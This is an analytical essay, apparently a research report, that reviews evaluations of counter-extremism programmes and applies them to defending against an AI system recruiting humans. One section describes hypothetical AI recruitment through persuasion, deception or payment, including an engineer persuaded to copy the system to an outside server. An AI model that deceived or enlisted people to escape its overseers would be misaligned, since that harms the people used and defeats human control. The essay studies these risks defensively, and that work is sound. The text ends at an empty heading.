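# Lessons from counter-extremism programmes for defending against recruitment by AI

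## What is recruitment, and where can a defence stop it?

Countering violent extremism (CVE, also written P/CVE or called counter-radicalisation) covers non-coercive programmes that aim to stop people from taking up political violence or to help them leave it. Governments built most of these programmes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments have also tried to make attacks harder to carry out, without trying to change anyone's convictions, through passenger screening, barriers, locked doors and guards. An AI system that pursued its own goals might need people to do what it could not do itself, and it might try to win them over much as extremist movements do. Whether the results of these two approaches can help defend against that depends on what recruitment consists of and where someone can interrupt it.

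### The chain from contact to attack

Recruitment to political violence has six links: contact, change of belief, commitment, access to means, attempt and success. A person first encounters a recruiter, a friend in the movement or its propaganda, and then comes to accept the cause and its case for violence. They resolve to take part, get the weapon, skill or access that the act needs, and make an attempt, which either fails or succeeds.

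Researchers proposed several chains of this sort after 2001, and *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) reviews the main ones. Moghaddam's 2005 "staircase" goes from a sense of injustice, through anger at the supposed culprits and moral acceptance of terrorism, to membership of a terrorist group and a readiness to see civilians as targets. Silber and Bhatt, two analysts at the New York Police Department, drew on eleven jihadist plots in six countries to propose four stages, the last of which ends in planning an attack. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that both models give too little attention to the most important step, the move from justifying violence to joining a violent group. Moghaddam makes it just one more stair, and Silber and Bhatt treat it as following naturally from the ideology.

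The order of the links is also less fixed than a staircase suggests. Sageman, who studied 172 participants in anti-Western jihad, found that family and friendship ties were the key to who became involved, and he later gave examples of people who adopted the ideology only after joining. It is therefore safest to treat the chain as a list of points where recruitment can stop. A recruit may adopt the beliefs last or not at all, but carrying out an attack always requires the means and an attempt.

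McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motivation why so few people with radical opinions act on them. They give the case of Humam al-Balawi, the suicide bomber who attacked a CIA base at Khost in Afghanistan. He had written violent jihadist material online for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

### Radical opinion and radical action

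McCauley and Moskalenko separate opinion from action by drawing two pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who do not care about a cause at its base, then those who sympathise with it, then those who justify violence for it, and at the top those who feel a personal duty to take up violence. The action pyramid has people who do nothing for the cause at its base, then activists who stay within the law, then radicals who break it, and at the top terrorists who attack civilians. A person can be high on one pyramid and low on the other, and can skip layers when moving up or down.

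Moskalenko and McCauley (2021), in *QAnon*, estimate the size of the two peaks for Muslims in the United States. About 3 per cent agreed in polls that jihad is a personal moral obligation, which they project to about 75,000 adults, although their own inputs, 3 per cent of 2.15 million, give 64,500. They compare this with a count that linked fewer than 100 American Muslims to terrorism between 2016 and 2018. Even if all of them had come from the 64,500, fewer than one in 600 people with the opinion would have acted in those three years. The poll they cite had only 211 respondents, so the 3 per cent is six or seven people, and the true figure could easily be a few times larger or smaller. Either way, only a small fraction of the people with the opinion would have acted. The base rate, meaning the share of a population that does the thing a programme tries to prevent, is even lower, at under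 100 in 2.15 million, or less than one in 21,000.

In their 2017 paper, the same two psychologists say that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act. The figure seems to come from comparing poll projections with counts of known offenders. Following individuals through their lives would be a much better way to establish that they never act. Still, there is little dispute that most never become violent. *Non-Involvement in Terrorist Violence*, an article in the research journal *Perspectives on Terrorism*, treats violence as an unlikely outcome of radicalisation: most people who adopt extremist views do nothing about them, or keep to activities such as raising funds and spreading propaganda.

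Conversely, some people who join in violence have no radical ideas when they start. People join to avenge a personal wrong, to help a friend who is already involved, to win status, or to get away from trouble at home. One of the few studies to compare violent and non-violent supporters of the same cause, by Bartlett, Birdwell and King (2010), covered 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda and 28 Muslim radicals who had stayed peaceful. Both groups felt some exclusion from society, distrusted government and hated Western foreign policy. Those who turned to violence often had peers who pressured them and gave status to people who were violent.

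Opinion does have some influence on action. McCauley and Moskalenko concede that their model has difficulty with one type of lone attacker, the socially connected person who acts without a group out of sympathy for victims. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. The survey evidence that McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) cite for the model in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* shows that willingness to take legal action and willingness to take illegal action are separate dimensions. This supports a division within the action pyramid more directly than it supports the gap between opinion and action. The raw counts are still the better evidence for that gap.

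### How CVE arose, and its three levels

European police and intelligence officers began to use the word "radicalisation" shortly after the 2001 attacks, when it simply meant anger, according to a 2016 paper from the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank. Its use began to grow with an internal European Union document of May 2004 that listed possible root causes of the anger. *‘Radicalisation’ and ‘Countering Radicalisation’* (Coolsaet, 2024) gives particular weight to the attacks in Europe in 2004 and 2005. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom pioneered counter-radicalisation policy and other states copied it, according to *The globalisation of Countering Violent Extremism policies*, a critical account by Kundnani and Hayes. President Obama launched an American initiative in February 2015, and the UN Secretary-General presented the United Nations' *Plan of Action to Prevent Violent Extremism*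 to the General Assembly in January 2016.

The counter-extremism field sorts its programmes using a scheme from public health. The *Introductory Guide* from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, distinguishes them by the stage at which they intervene.

**Primary prevention** addresses the general population or whole communities. Under the Obama initiative, the federal government gave millions of dollars to community programmes involving faith leaders, educators and local organisations in more than a dozen American cities, including Los Angeles, Boston and Minneapolis. Moskalenko and McCauley do not call these programmes primary prevention, but the programmes belong at this level because their audience was broad.

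**Secondary prevention** addresses people who seem to be at risk. Channel, in England and Wales, is the clearest example, and the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes how it works. Anyone worried about a person, such as a teacher, doctor or relative, can refer them to the police. Specialist officers assess how susceptible the person is and what risk they pose. Suitable cases go to a panel chaired by the local authority, with members from the police, schools, social services and mental health care. The panel can offer mentoring, theological guidance, education or careers help, and the person (or a parent, for those under 18) must consent. According to the National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high*, there were 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, and the police judged 78 per cent of them ineligible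 for Channel, usually because they saw no risk of radicalisation.

**Tertiary prevention** addresses people who are already involved. Britain has a Desistance and Disengagement Programme for this purpose. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) describes the government's aim at this stage as enabling people who have engaged in terrorism to disengage and rehabilitate. CREST defines disengagement as a change of behaviour, so a person can disengage without changing any of their opinions.

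### Three kinds of defence

A defence can act on the recruiter, the person the recruiter wants, or the barrier the recruit would have to get past. The table shows where each falls on the chain.

| Link | What an attack needs at this point | Defence that acts here | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | A recruiter or a message reaches someone | Recruiter-side measure | Removing a recruiter's accounts |
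| Change of belief | The person accepts the cause | Diffuse defence | Counter-messages on radio or social media |
| Commitment | The person resolves to take part | Diffuse defence | Mentoring |
| Access to means | The person gets a weapon, skill or entry | Point defence | Checks on buyers of explosive ingredients |
| Attempt | The person gets to the target | Point defence | Screening at the entrance |
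| Success | The act does what it was for | Point defence | A locked door that holds |

A diffuse defence tries to make many people harder to recruit. Primary prevention is diffuse by design. Channel also has to reach many people who would never have acted, even though each panel deals with one person, because nobody can tell in advance which of several thousand people would have. Baumgardner-Zuzik, DeYoung and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing/Countering Violent Extremism Systematic Mixed Methods Review*, set out the reasoning behind such programmes as if-then statements. For example, if credible people counter extremist ideas and the audience engages with the message, then "violent extremist sympathy and participation" will fall. Five of the review's six main statements end with both sympathy and participation, but a programme can reduce sympathy among a thousand people without stopping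 the one who would take part. Evaluators mostly measure sympathy, because violence is too rare to count in a small group. Anything they measure in place of violence, such as attitudes, self-esteem or trust, is a proxy outcome. Glazzard, Zeuthen and White (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism*, found that evidence of an effect on terrorism itself was "very scarce".

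A point defence is a safeguard at a place, object or procedure that an attacker must get past. Physical point defences are known as target hardening, but a point defence can also be procedural, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Point defences don't require a theory of why people turn to violence. Many start on a known date, so researchers can compare the level and trend of events before and after it, a design called interrupted time series.

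A recruiter-side measure removes, restricts or changes the recruiter. With this kind of measure, unlike the other two, one success can spare everyone the recruiter would have approached, provided nobody replaces the recruiter.

British counter-terrorism strategy divides the work in a similar way. The National Audit Office lists four parts: Prevent, which aims to stop people becoming terrorists or supporting them; Pursue, which aims to stop attacks; Protect, which strengthens defences against an attack; and Prepare, which limits the damage. Prevent is mostly diffuse defence, and Protect is point defence. Pursue can act at different points on the chain, since the police can arrest a recruiter before contact or a plotter shortly before the attempt. Prepare covers what happens after the last step of the chain.

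### When the recruiter is an AI system

In AI recruitment, an AI system uses persuasion, attachment, deception or payment to get people to act for a goal that the system pursues. An extremist who has a chatbot write his leaflets does not count, because the goal is still his. Finding out how often AI recruitment has happened requires evidence about AI, not the history of terrorism.

A human ally is anyone who advances the system's goals, knowingly or not. There are three kinds, illustrated here with hypothetical examples. A *convinced supporter* believes in the system's goals, like an engineer who has come to think the system deserves its freedom and copies it to an outside server. A *deceived helper* is misled about what he is doing, like a clerk who carries out an instruction he thinks came from his manager. A *paid helper* does a job for a fee without asking what it is for, such as renting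 a computer in his own name. One person can be two of these at once.

Only the convinced supporter has to change their beliefs about the cause. So it seems that a defence against persuasion would do little about the other two, while a check on the server, the instruction or the rental could catch all three. This is an inference from the definitions, and no study of AI systems supports it. The problem is partly familiar from counter-extremism, since people have also joined extremist groups for love, status or money.

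### The arithmetic of a defence

A simple formula puts the chain into numbers:

*expected successful attacks = people reached × share who come to attempt × share of attempts that succeed*

The first term covers contact, the second covers belief, commitment and access to means, and the third covers what happens once someone makes an attempt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recruiter reaches 1,000,000 people, 1 in 10,000 of them makes an attempt, and 10 per cent of attempts succeed. That gives 100 attempts and 10 successes. A diffuse defence that halves recruitment leaves 50 attempts and 5 successes. A point defence that cuts the success rate to 2 per cent leaves all 100 attempts and 2 successes.

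Because the terms multiply, an equal proportional cut does equal good wherever it falls. The example therefore does not prove that point defence is better, since it compares a cut of 50 per cent with a cut of 80 per cent. A diffuse defence that reduced recruitment by 80 per cent would also leave 2, as would a recruiter-side measure that brought the number of people reached down to 200,000. In practice, the approaches differ in how large a cut each can achieve, at what cost, and how anyone would know, which the formula does not cover. Some measures also do not fit neatly into one category. Checks on buyers of explosives are a point defence, but they lower the second term, since people who cannot get the means never make an attempt.

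The expected number of successes can mislead when a single success would be a catastrophe. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number. That chance is above 99 per cent whether m is 10 or 5, and still about 86 per cent when m is 2. To bring it under 10 per cent with 100 attempts, the defender would have to hold the success rate to about 1 in 1,000.

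The calculation makes three simplifying assumptions. First, attempts are independent, so attackers learn nothing from a failure and a success inspires no imitators. Second, there is one target, and every attempt meets the same defence. Third, there is no displacement, meaning that attacks do not shift to another target, method, place or time after a defender protects one. If half of the attackers go elsewhere, the 2 per cent applies only to the half that stayed. The calculation can also understate the benefit of a defence. Attacks on unprotected targets sometimes decrease too, an effect known in the literature as diffusion of benefits and called spillover protection here. Guarding a target may also deter people from trying at all, in which case a measure aimed at the third term also lowers the second.

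## What do evaluations of counter-extremism programmes show?

In 2016 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office listed more than 2,000 projects against extremism in Germany alone. Jugl, Lösel and colleagues (2021) cite that count in *Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism*. They searched the international literature for programmes whose results had been measured quantitatively and found eight.

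Their study is a systematic review, in which reviewers decide in advance what evidence qualifies, search many databases for it and report everything that qualifies. Other teams have systematically reviewed research on counter-messages, police partnerships, individual casework and programmes for people leaving a movement. Several of these reviews come from the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews on social policy. The same few evaluations appear in more than one review, so agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it seems.

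### An average effect of 0.50

Jugl and colleagues used broad inclusion criteria. They accepted any kind of extremism, all three levels of prevention and any study design that gave usable numbers, even one without a comparison group. The programme had to work with people face to face, which ruled out media campaigns, and the evaluation had to date from 2000 to 2019. Their searches returned 14,020 records. After screening the titles, they read 158 abstracts and then 72 full reports, and included eight reports containing nine evaluations.

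The evaluators had used different questionnaires, so the reviewers converted every result to a common measure, Cohen's *d*:

*d = (average score of participants − average score of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Evaluations without a comparison group used participants' own scores from before the programme instead. Across 13 outcomes, the mean *d* was 0.50 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.50 means that the average participant did better than about 69 per cent of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

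This average combines results ranging from −0.59 to 1.48. Jugl and colleagues calculate that about 90 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular programme would achieve.

Five of the nine evaluations had no comparison group. The evaluators tested people before and after the programme and credited it with the change, but other things can produce the same change. People who join a programme at a low point tend to improve anyway. Participants learn which answers the trainers would like to hear. Those who dislike the course may drop out, leaving their scores out of the results. The evaluation of Diamant, a three-month Dutch course for Muslim teenagers and young adults, began with 46 people and ended with 32 to analyse. For a German school workshop on Salafism, 22 pupils filled in the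 first questionnaire and 30 the second, so the two groups cannot have been the same. The largest effect, 1.48, was for a course called Being Muslim Being British. It was calculated from as many as 238 pieces of discussion and writing from a group of 81, but several pieces from one person are not independent evidence.

These are good reasons to expect weak designs to exaggerate effects, but the nine evaluations show little sign of it. For attitudes and other psychological outcomes, the simple average effect is 0.61 in the evaluations without a comparison group and 0.58 in those with one. Jugl and colleagues also found no significant link between design quality and effect size. However, nine evaluations are too few to detect anything but a very strong link, and the controlled studies also have problems.

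A bigger difficulty is that most outcomes were participants' own reports of their attitudes. The reviewers class the outcomes of three evaluations as behaviour, but that category includes stated willingness to join an extremist group and styles of handling conflict. The three effects were 1.22, 0.25 and −0.59. The negative one comes from a Kenyan version of the British course, whose 24 participants included members of the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The participants' attitudes improved by more than one standard deviation while the behavioural measure got worse. One small study without a comparison group cannot establish that the course did harm, but it illustrates why improved attitudes are weak evidence about conduct, as McCauley and Moskalenko's separation of opinion from action would suggest.

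Jugl and colleagues also report that programmes did better when they mixed participants from different ethnic backgrounds, and when they combined people at risk with members of the general population. The reviewers acknowledge that both findings come from the same three evaluations. These covered the British, Scottish and Kenyan versions of one course, and none had a comparison group. The review's figure for secondary prevention, a non-significant 0.25, comes entirely from Diamant. A government could not use these comparisons to choose between types of programme.

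### The better-controlled studies

Only one of the nine evaluations assigned people at random. Amjad and Wood (2009) worked with 92 Muslim students in Pakistan, aged 21 to 29. Half attended a 100-minute lecture and discussion about Jews, led by a British-Pakistani psychologist. The aim was to weaken prejudice and acceptance of aggression, and thereby reduce willingness to join extremist organisations. Jugl and colleagues calculated an effect size of 0.97 for attitudes and 1.22 for the outcome they class as behaviour. The latter is equivalent to roughly a ninefold difference in odds.

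Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much beforehand, but students who had just heard a persuasive lecture may simply have given the answers it recommended. An effect this large from less than two hours of teaching is also surprising enough that the study needs repeating before anyone relies on the result. With 46 students in each group, the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.79.

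The largest evaluation concerns former members of the Tamil Tigers, who fought for an independent Tamil state in Sri Lanka. The government put them through seven kinds of training in rehabilitation centres for at least a year. Webber and colleagues (2017) evaluated the programme using the theory that people turn to extremism partly to feel that they matter. On that theory, schooling, job training and psychological support should help most, because they give people another way to feel that they matter.

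Webber and colleagues measured extremist attitudes before and after the programme in 490 people who received the full version and 111 who received a minimal one. These attitudes declined more in the full group (*d* = 0.40). They also compared 179 former Tamil Tigers who had been through the programme with 144 members of the community, and found the former Tigers less extreme (*d* = 0.64).

Both results favour the programme, and the samples are far larger than any others in the field. But the detainees were not assigned at random, and those in the full programme were on average four years younger than those in the minimal one. The second comparison has no baseline measurement, so it cannot show that anyone changed. Former detainees also have an obvious reason to sound moderate when a researcher asks about separatism, and this explanation is harder to dismiss because they sounded more moderate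 than people who had not been through the programme. Even if the change in attitudes was real, the detainees had no organisation to rejoin, because the Sri Lankan army had destroyed the Tigers by 2009. A programme for members of a movement that is still recruiting would have a harder task.

In the third controlled study, Williams and colleagues (2016) evaluated a community programme in the United States run by WORDE, a non-profit group of Muslim scholars and community leaders. The programme held town hall meetings, built a referral network for people who seemed to be at high risk, and brought people of different backgrounds together for voluntary work such as preparing food for the homeless. The researchers compared 133 participants with 46 non-participants, using a statistical method to match people who seemed equally likely to take part. They measured outcomes such as community engagement,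 well-being and attitudes to other groups.

The effect was 0.32, and Jugl and colleagues give a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.42. That is oddly narrow, because a single measure on a sample of this size would normally give an interval from about zero to 0.66. The calculation probably averaged many measures from the same people as if they were independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

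### Counter-narratives

A counter-narrative is a message that challenges the story extremists use to justify violence. It might dispute their account of events or present a member of the hated group who does not fit the stereotype. Counter-narratives are the clearest example of diffuse defence, since one broadcast or video can reach millions of people. They are also easier to test than mentoring, because a researcher can show the message to a randomly chosen half of a group.

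In the Campbell review *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020) found 2,063 records and kept 19 studies. Twelve were randomised trials, a much higher proportion than among the studies of face-to-face programmes. Overall, the counter-narratives had a small effect on risk factors for radicalisation. They reduced hostility to the other group, favouritism towards one's own, and fears for one's safety or resources ("realistic" threat perceptions). They did not clearly reduce perceived threats to values and ways of life ("symbolic" threat perceptions) or automatic associations (implicit bias).

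Examples that contradicted a stereotype, alternative accounts of events, and inoculation (in which people practise producing arguments against propaganda) reduced the risk factors overall, but straightforward persuasion did not.

The review's most important question is whether counter-narratives reduced the intention to act violently. Carthy and colleagues describe the evidence on outcomes of this kind in three different ways: "sparse yet discouraging" in their abstract, "no effect" in a heading of their summary, and "inconclusive" a few paragraphs later. Few studies measured the outcome, so the fairest conclusion is that nobody has shown that counter-narratives reduce violent intent, and that the little evidence available is not encouraging.

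The participants were mainly university and school students, most of the studies took place in North America, and most of the counter-messages challenged a hostile portrayal of another group. Much of this research is about ordinary prejudice, so it may apply poorly to someone who already follows a violent movement and distrusts whoever made the counter-message.

Evaluations of real campaigns are more directly relevant but provide much weaker evidence. In *Do CVE counter-messaging campaigns work?*, Reed, Glazzard and Treacy summarise their review of 30 reports on 25 campaigns, most of them on social media. They rated one report as high quality, eight as moderate and 21 as low. Most campaigns were evaluated using figures such as views and engagement, combined with other methods such as analysis of comments. Some reported that viewers felt better able to challenge extremism among their friends,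 or approved of working with the police. None of the evaluations measured a change in behaviour.

Sixteen of the 25 campaigns reported no theory or guideline behind their design, and only two explained how their messages were supposed to produce the intended result. Reed and colleagues still see a case for such campaigns as part of a wider effort that includes more offline work. They are also encouraged by four randomised trials since 2020, which may mean the quality of the evidence is starting to improve.

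### Casework and police partnerships

Governments put much of their hope in work with individuals. Channel is a form of case management, in which staff assess a person, plan and deliver support for that person's needs, and decide when to close the case. In *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024) searched for evaluations of this method in seven languages. They found 47 studies of how such programmes operate, but none with a strong enough comparison to judge whether the programmes work.

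The 47 studies describe difficulties that a future evaluation would have to overcome. Staff use assessment tools inconsistently and interpret risk differently. They hesitate to close cases and struggle to keep track of people afterwards. There is also little agreement on how to interpret changes in a client, so evaluators have no stable measure of improvement.

The evidence on partnerships between the police and other bodies is almost as thin. *Multiagency programs with police as a partner for reducing radicalisation to violence* (Mazerolle, Cherney and colleagues, 2021) found five studies of effectiveness among 7,384 records. Four measured how well agencies worked together, for example whether grants from the US Department of Homeland Security made police forces better prepared. The fifth, the WORDE evaluation, surveyed volunteers. Mazerolle and colleagues point out that none of the five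 tested an effect on people who were radicalised or at risk. A separate Campbell review in 2020, on police efforts to strengthen ties with and within communities, was based on a single study, according to *Interventions to Prevent Cognitive and Behavioural Violent Radicalisation* (Valdebenito and Eisner, 2025).

There is more research on the criminal justice system as a whole, but it addresses other questions. Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, screened 63,763 records and found 70 eligible studies, including 16 randomised trials. Fifty-eight of the 70 concerned policing. Twenty measured terrorism itself, 14 of them by counting incidents, and very few measured extremism or radicalisation. Evaluators of prevention programmes mostly measure extremism or radicalisation rather than terrorism itself.

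One study of young people comes close to measuring recruitment. *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) searched 20 academic and 50 other sources for programmes that work with people aged 19 or under outside the courts and prisons. It included 29 studies, only one of which provided evidence on effectiveness. That study, Kolbe (2019), compared at-risk young people who attended a group programme with others who attended it and also had individual support at home. Those with the home support were less likely to join a violent extremist group.

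The odds of joining were 82 per cent lower in the group with home support (odds ratio 0.18), but the interval around that estimate runs from a 10 per cent reduction to a 96 per cent reduction. Lewis and colleagues rated the study as having a serious risk of bias in their 2025 review. The study also compared group work with and without home support. If the result is sound, it shows that home support adds something to group work, but not whether the group work itself did any good.

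### Helping people leave

Tertiary programmes, which work with people already involved in extremism, can try to change their beliefs or their circumstances. A Canadian review, *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs*, found 17 sufficiently robust evaluations of such programmes among 11,836 documents. Deradicalisation, which targets beliefs, was harder to carry out and on average less effective than helping people to disengage and return to society. Evaluators most often described education, job training and social contact as the successful components. Religious instruction and online attempts to argue with violent ideology did less well.

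The reviewers also identify conditions that made programmes easier to deliver: trained staff who cooperate, a good relationship between counsellor and client, psychological support, and relatives who can be a good influence. They recommend principles that prison services already use with ordinary offenders, such as giving the most intensive help to those at greatest risk and focusing it on the problems that contribute to their offending.

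The finding that practical help did better than argument is plausible and fits the evidence that many people join for reasons other than belief. But the reviewers reached it by comparing programmes that differed in country, clients and definition of success, without pooling the results statistically. They warn that the underlying studies have substantial weaknesses. Education and job training may also look more effective because more cooperative people sign up for them. A check of studies published between 2020 and 2024 largely reproduced the conclusions, but this adds support only if the newer studies avoided the same weaknesses.

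### Programmes that did harm

Prevention programmes can also make matters worse. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Primary and Secondary Prevention Programs* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) covers 33 evaluations from 2009 to 2019, selected from the same pool of 11,836 documents. Some reported harmful effects, mostly from programmes that were aimed at particular ethnic or religious groups or that concentrated on surveillance and monitoring. The programmes with good results tried to strengthen factors that may protect people from radicalisation.

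A programme could do harm in several ways. Singling out Muslims signals to them that the state sees them as suspects. Valdebenito and Eisner mention the resulting stigma and loss of trust between minorities and public institutions. Sydes and colleagues describe how heavy surveillance can go further, isolating the groups that recruiters target and giving some of their members a motive for revenge. Partnerships between agencies can fail less visibly. Mazerolle and colleagues note that each agency may assume another is dealing with a case, and that support that is supposed to be voluntary may become coercive.

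It is unclear how common the harm is. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues included interview studies as well as quantitative ones, so a reported harm may be a participant's account of feeling watched, which is a real harm but different from a measured rise in extremism. They found small or biased samples, weak designs and conflicts of interest throughout the 33 studies. Many evaluators never looked for negative effects, so published studies may well understate them.

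Even a very small harm could matter when the base rate is as low as it is among American Muslims, at under one in 21,000. A programme that reached all of them and stopped everyone who would otherwise have acted would prevent at most one case per 21,000 people. If it also alienated one in 10,000 into violence, it would create about two new cases for each one it prevented. Only the base rate is a real figure here, and no evaluation of the size described in this section could detect an effect of one in 10,000 in either direction. The possibility of such harm is a reason to avoid programmes that single out a community unless the expected benefit is large. Help that people choose for themselves, or that schools offer to every pupil, carries less of this risk.

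### The case that some programmes work

Most of the evidence favours these programmes. Twelve of the 13 effects that Jugl and colleagues collected are positive, and for eight of them the confidence interval excludes zero. The one randomised trial found a large effect. The biggest study, with several hundred former fighters, found moderate effects in two comparisons. The study of home support, the closest anyone has come to measuring actual recruitment, found a large reduction. Some of the soundest studies that Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues reviewed also support strengthening protective factors, so the favourable results do not come only from the weakest studies.

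Evidence from neighbouring fields can also be used to argue for these programmes. The things that seem to protect people from extremism are much the same as those that protect them from youth violence: good relations with parents, self-control, success at school, law-abiding friends and a steady job. Programmes that teach children social skills have been tested in far more controlled trials than counter-extremism programmes, with significant positive effects. Jugl and colleagues note that their own average effect of 0.50 is similar to what reviewers find for youth violence. On this argument, a programme that builds the same strengths in people at risk of extremism already has a good deal of evidence behind it, even if nobody has tested that exact programme.

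The 2025 youth review notes that a lack of evidence that these programmes work does not mean they fail, and that the evidence for dealing with young people through the courts is no better.

The argument from neighbouring fields is the most useful of these, but it applies to some programmes more than others. The 2024 review by Lewis and colleagues also covered methods for reducing other kinds of violence, and results were mixed for mentoring, which counter-extremism programmes use widely, and for multi-systemic therapy, an intensive family-based treatment. The evidence from outside the field is therefore good for teaching social skills to children but much weaker for mentoring adults who are drifting towards a movement.

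The run of positive results also deserves some suspicion, because disappointing evaluations may have gone unpublished. Jugl and colleagues tested for this publication bias and found no sign of it, but such tests can detect little with so few studies. Reed and colleagues suspect that many campaigns either are not evaluated or keep their findings private.

The disagreement, then, is about whether changing what many people say reduces the number who act. The Pakistani lecture and the Sri Lankan training probably changed what people said, at least for a while. If such statements reflect the risk of joining, even short and cheap programmes could be worthwhile. But if the few who would act are also the least likely to attend, or to change, the same programmes could improve questionnaire answers without preventing anyone from joining. Only the study of home support measured joining itself, and it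 is too small and too open to bias to answer the question.

### How governments evaluate now

Better evidence is arriving slowly. Bressan, Stoffel and Heidrich (2025), in *Trends in Violent Extremism, Prevention and Evaluation*, surveyed specialists in 11 countries on five continents every year from 2023 to 2025. In all three years, few reported that evaluations happened "often" or "very often". In 2025, only four of the 32 respondents (12.5 per cent) reported this for secondary prevention.

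The organisations that run programmes are also their most common evaluators, named by 81 per cent of respondents, compared with 78 per cent for university researchers and 75 per cent for independent consultants. Governments usually initiate the evaluations, which are most often funded from the programme's own budget. Evaluators who depend on the programme have a reason to judge it favourably. A Czech respondent described the results as "more report than evaluation", and a Kenyan respondent said that evaluations tend to follow the funding cycle, whether or not the programme has had time to produce results.

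Even good evaluations may have little influence. In 2023, six of 37 experts (16 per cent) saw no mechanism for using evaluation results, or knew of none. In 2025, 23 of 32 (72 per cent) gave that answer. The size of the change is uncertain because the survey had only two or three experts per country and put "none exists" and "none that I know of" in one category, but the change is hard to explain by noise alone. Bressan and colleagues call this the field's greatest problem, and recommend that funders and programmes agree in advance on how they will respond to a negative result.

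Valdebenito and Eisner published the plan for a new, larger meta-analysis in August 2025, but the review does not appear to be out yet. It will cover programmes for people over 12 who are at risk or already involved, and will leave out media campaigns and physical security. They intend to report randomised trials separately from weaker designs, and to use a statistical model that allows for several outcomes from the same study. Both choices would make the results more reliable than the average of 0.50, but they cannot make up for the shortage of good studies.

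## Why is it hard to tell whether prevention worked?

Most counter-extremism programmes have not been shown to work, but few have been shown to fail either. Showing failure would take a study precise enough to rule out any benefit worth paying for, and hardly anyone has run one. The closest evidence of failure comes from the few programmes whose evaluators reported harm, and from counter-messages that relied on straightforward persuasion and left risk factors unchanged. For casework such as Channel, no study has had a strong enough comparison to support a conclusion either way.

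When the outcome is rare, a small study may be unable to tell a useless programme from a perfect one. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 would go on to attempt an attack, and that an evaluator follows 1,000 people who took part in a programme and 1,000 who did not. The evaluator will probably find no attackers in either group, whatever the programme does. The chance of this is 82 per cent if the programme is useless, 86 per cent if it stops half of all attackers, and 90 per cent if it stops every one.

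### How large a trial would have to be

A standard formula gives the number of people that a trial needs in each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

p₁ is the share of people who become attackers without the programme, and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so a useless programme has a 1 in 20 chance of seeming to make a difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so a programme with the assumed effect has a 4 in 5 chance of producing a statistically significant result.

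To detect a fall in attackers from 1 in 10,000 people to 1 in 20,000, the trial needs about 470,000 people in each group. The evaluator would expect about 47 attackers in the group without the programme and 23 or 24 in the group with it. If the programme stopped only one attacker in five, the trial would need about 3.5 million people in each group.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are right only if the police identify every attacker and researchers lose track of nobody and assign people individually. Many prevention programmes go to whole schools or towns. People in the same school or town influence one another, so a trial that assigns whole schools or towns needs even more people.

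To detect that a programme halves a rare outcome, a trial needs about 47 divided by the base rate in each group. At a base rate of 1 in 21,000, the upper limit for American Muslims, each group needs nearly a million people. If 1 person in 100 would otherwise attack, about 4,700 per group are enough.

Studying attitudes takes far fewer participants than studying attacks. Detecting a fall from 3 to 2 per cent in the share of people who endorse violence takes about 3,800 people in each group. If the outcome is an average questionnaire score, about 63 in each group are enough to detect a *d* of 0.50, the mean effect that Jugl and colleagues calculated. An evaluator with a short grant and a few dozen participants can hope to learn something about attitudes, but nothing about attacks.

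### Do changes in attitude predict violence?

A proxy outcome is useful only if programmes that change it also change the amount of violence. There is some evidence for a link. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues (2020) that separated radical attitudes, intentions and violent behaviour. Similar factors predicted both attitudes and behaviour, and psychological traits explained more than social and demographic characteristics.

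This makes it more plausible that one programme could reduce both. But two outcomes can share a cause without either leading to the other. If a humiliation makes a man hostile to a minority and ready for violence, a course that makes his answers about the minority less hostile may leave him just as ready for violence. To test the link properly, researchers would have to assign people to a programme at random, measure their attitudes afterwards and follow them long enough to count attacks. That would again require hundreds of thousands of participants.

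It also matters which attitude evaluators measure. *Beyond Religion*, Watson's policy brief for the Global Public Policy Institute, draws on interviews with 23 policymakers, practitioners and experts. She argues that evaluators of programmes against Islamist extremism tended to ask how far participants' opinions about religion had changed, so they could not find out whether other motives, such as the wish to belong or the prospect of a job, had more influence on who joined. Programmes aimed at religious belief also tended to reach people who were unlikely ever to become violent, even if they sympathised with an extremist group.

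Some proxies are closer to an attack, such as joining a violent group, trying to travel to a conflict or looking for a weapon. These are more common than attacks and harder to disguise than an opinion on a form. The small study of home support for young people, which measured whether they joined a violent group, is one of the few to use such an outcome.

### Picking out the few who would act

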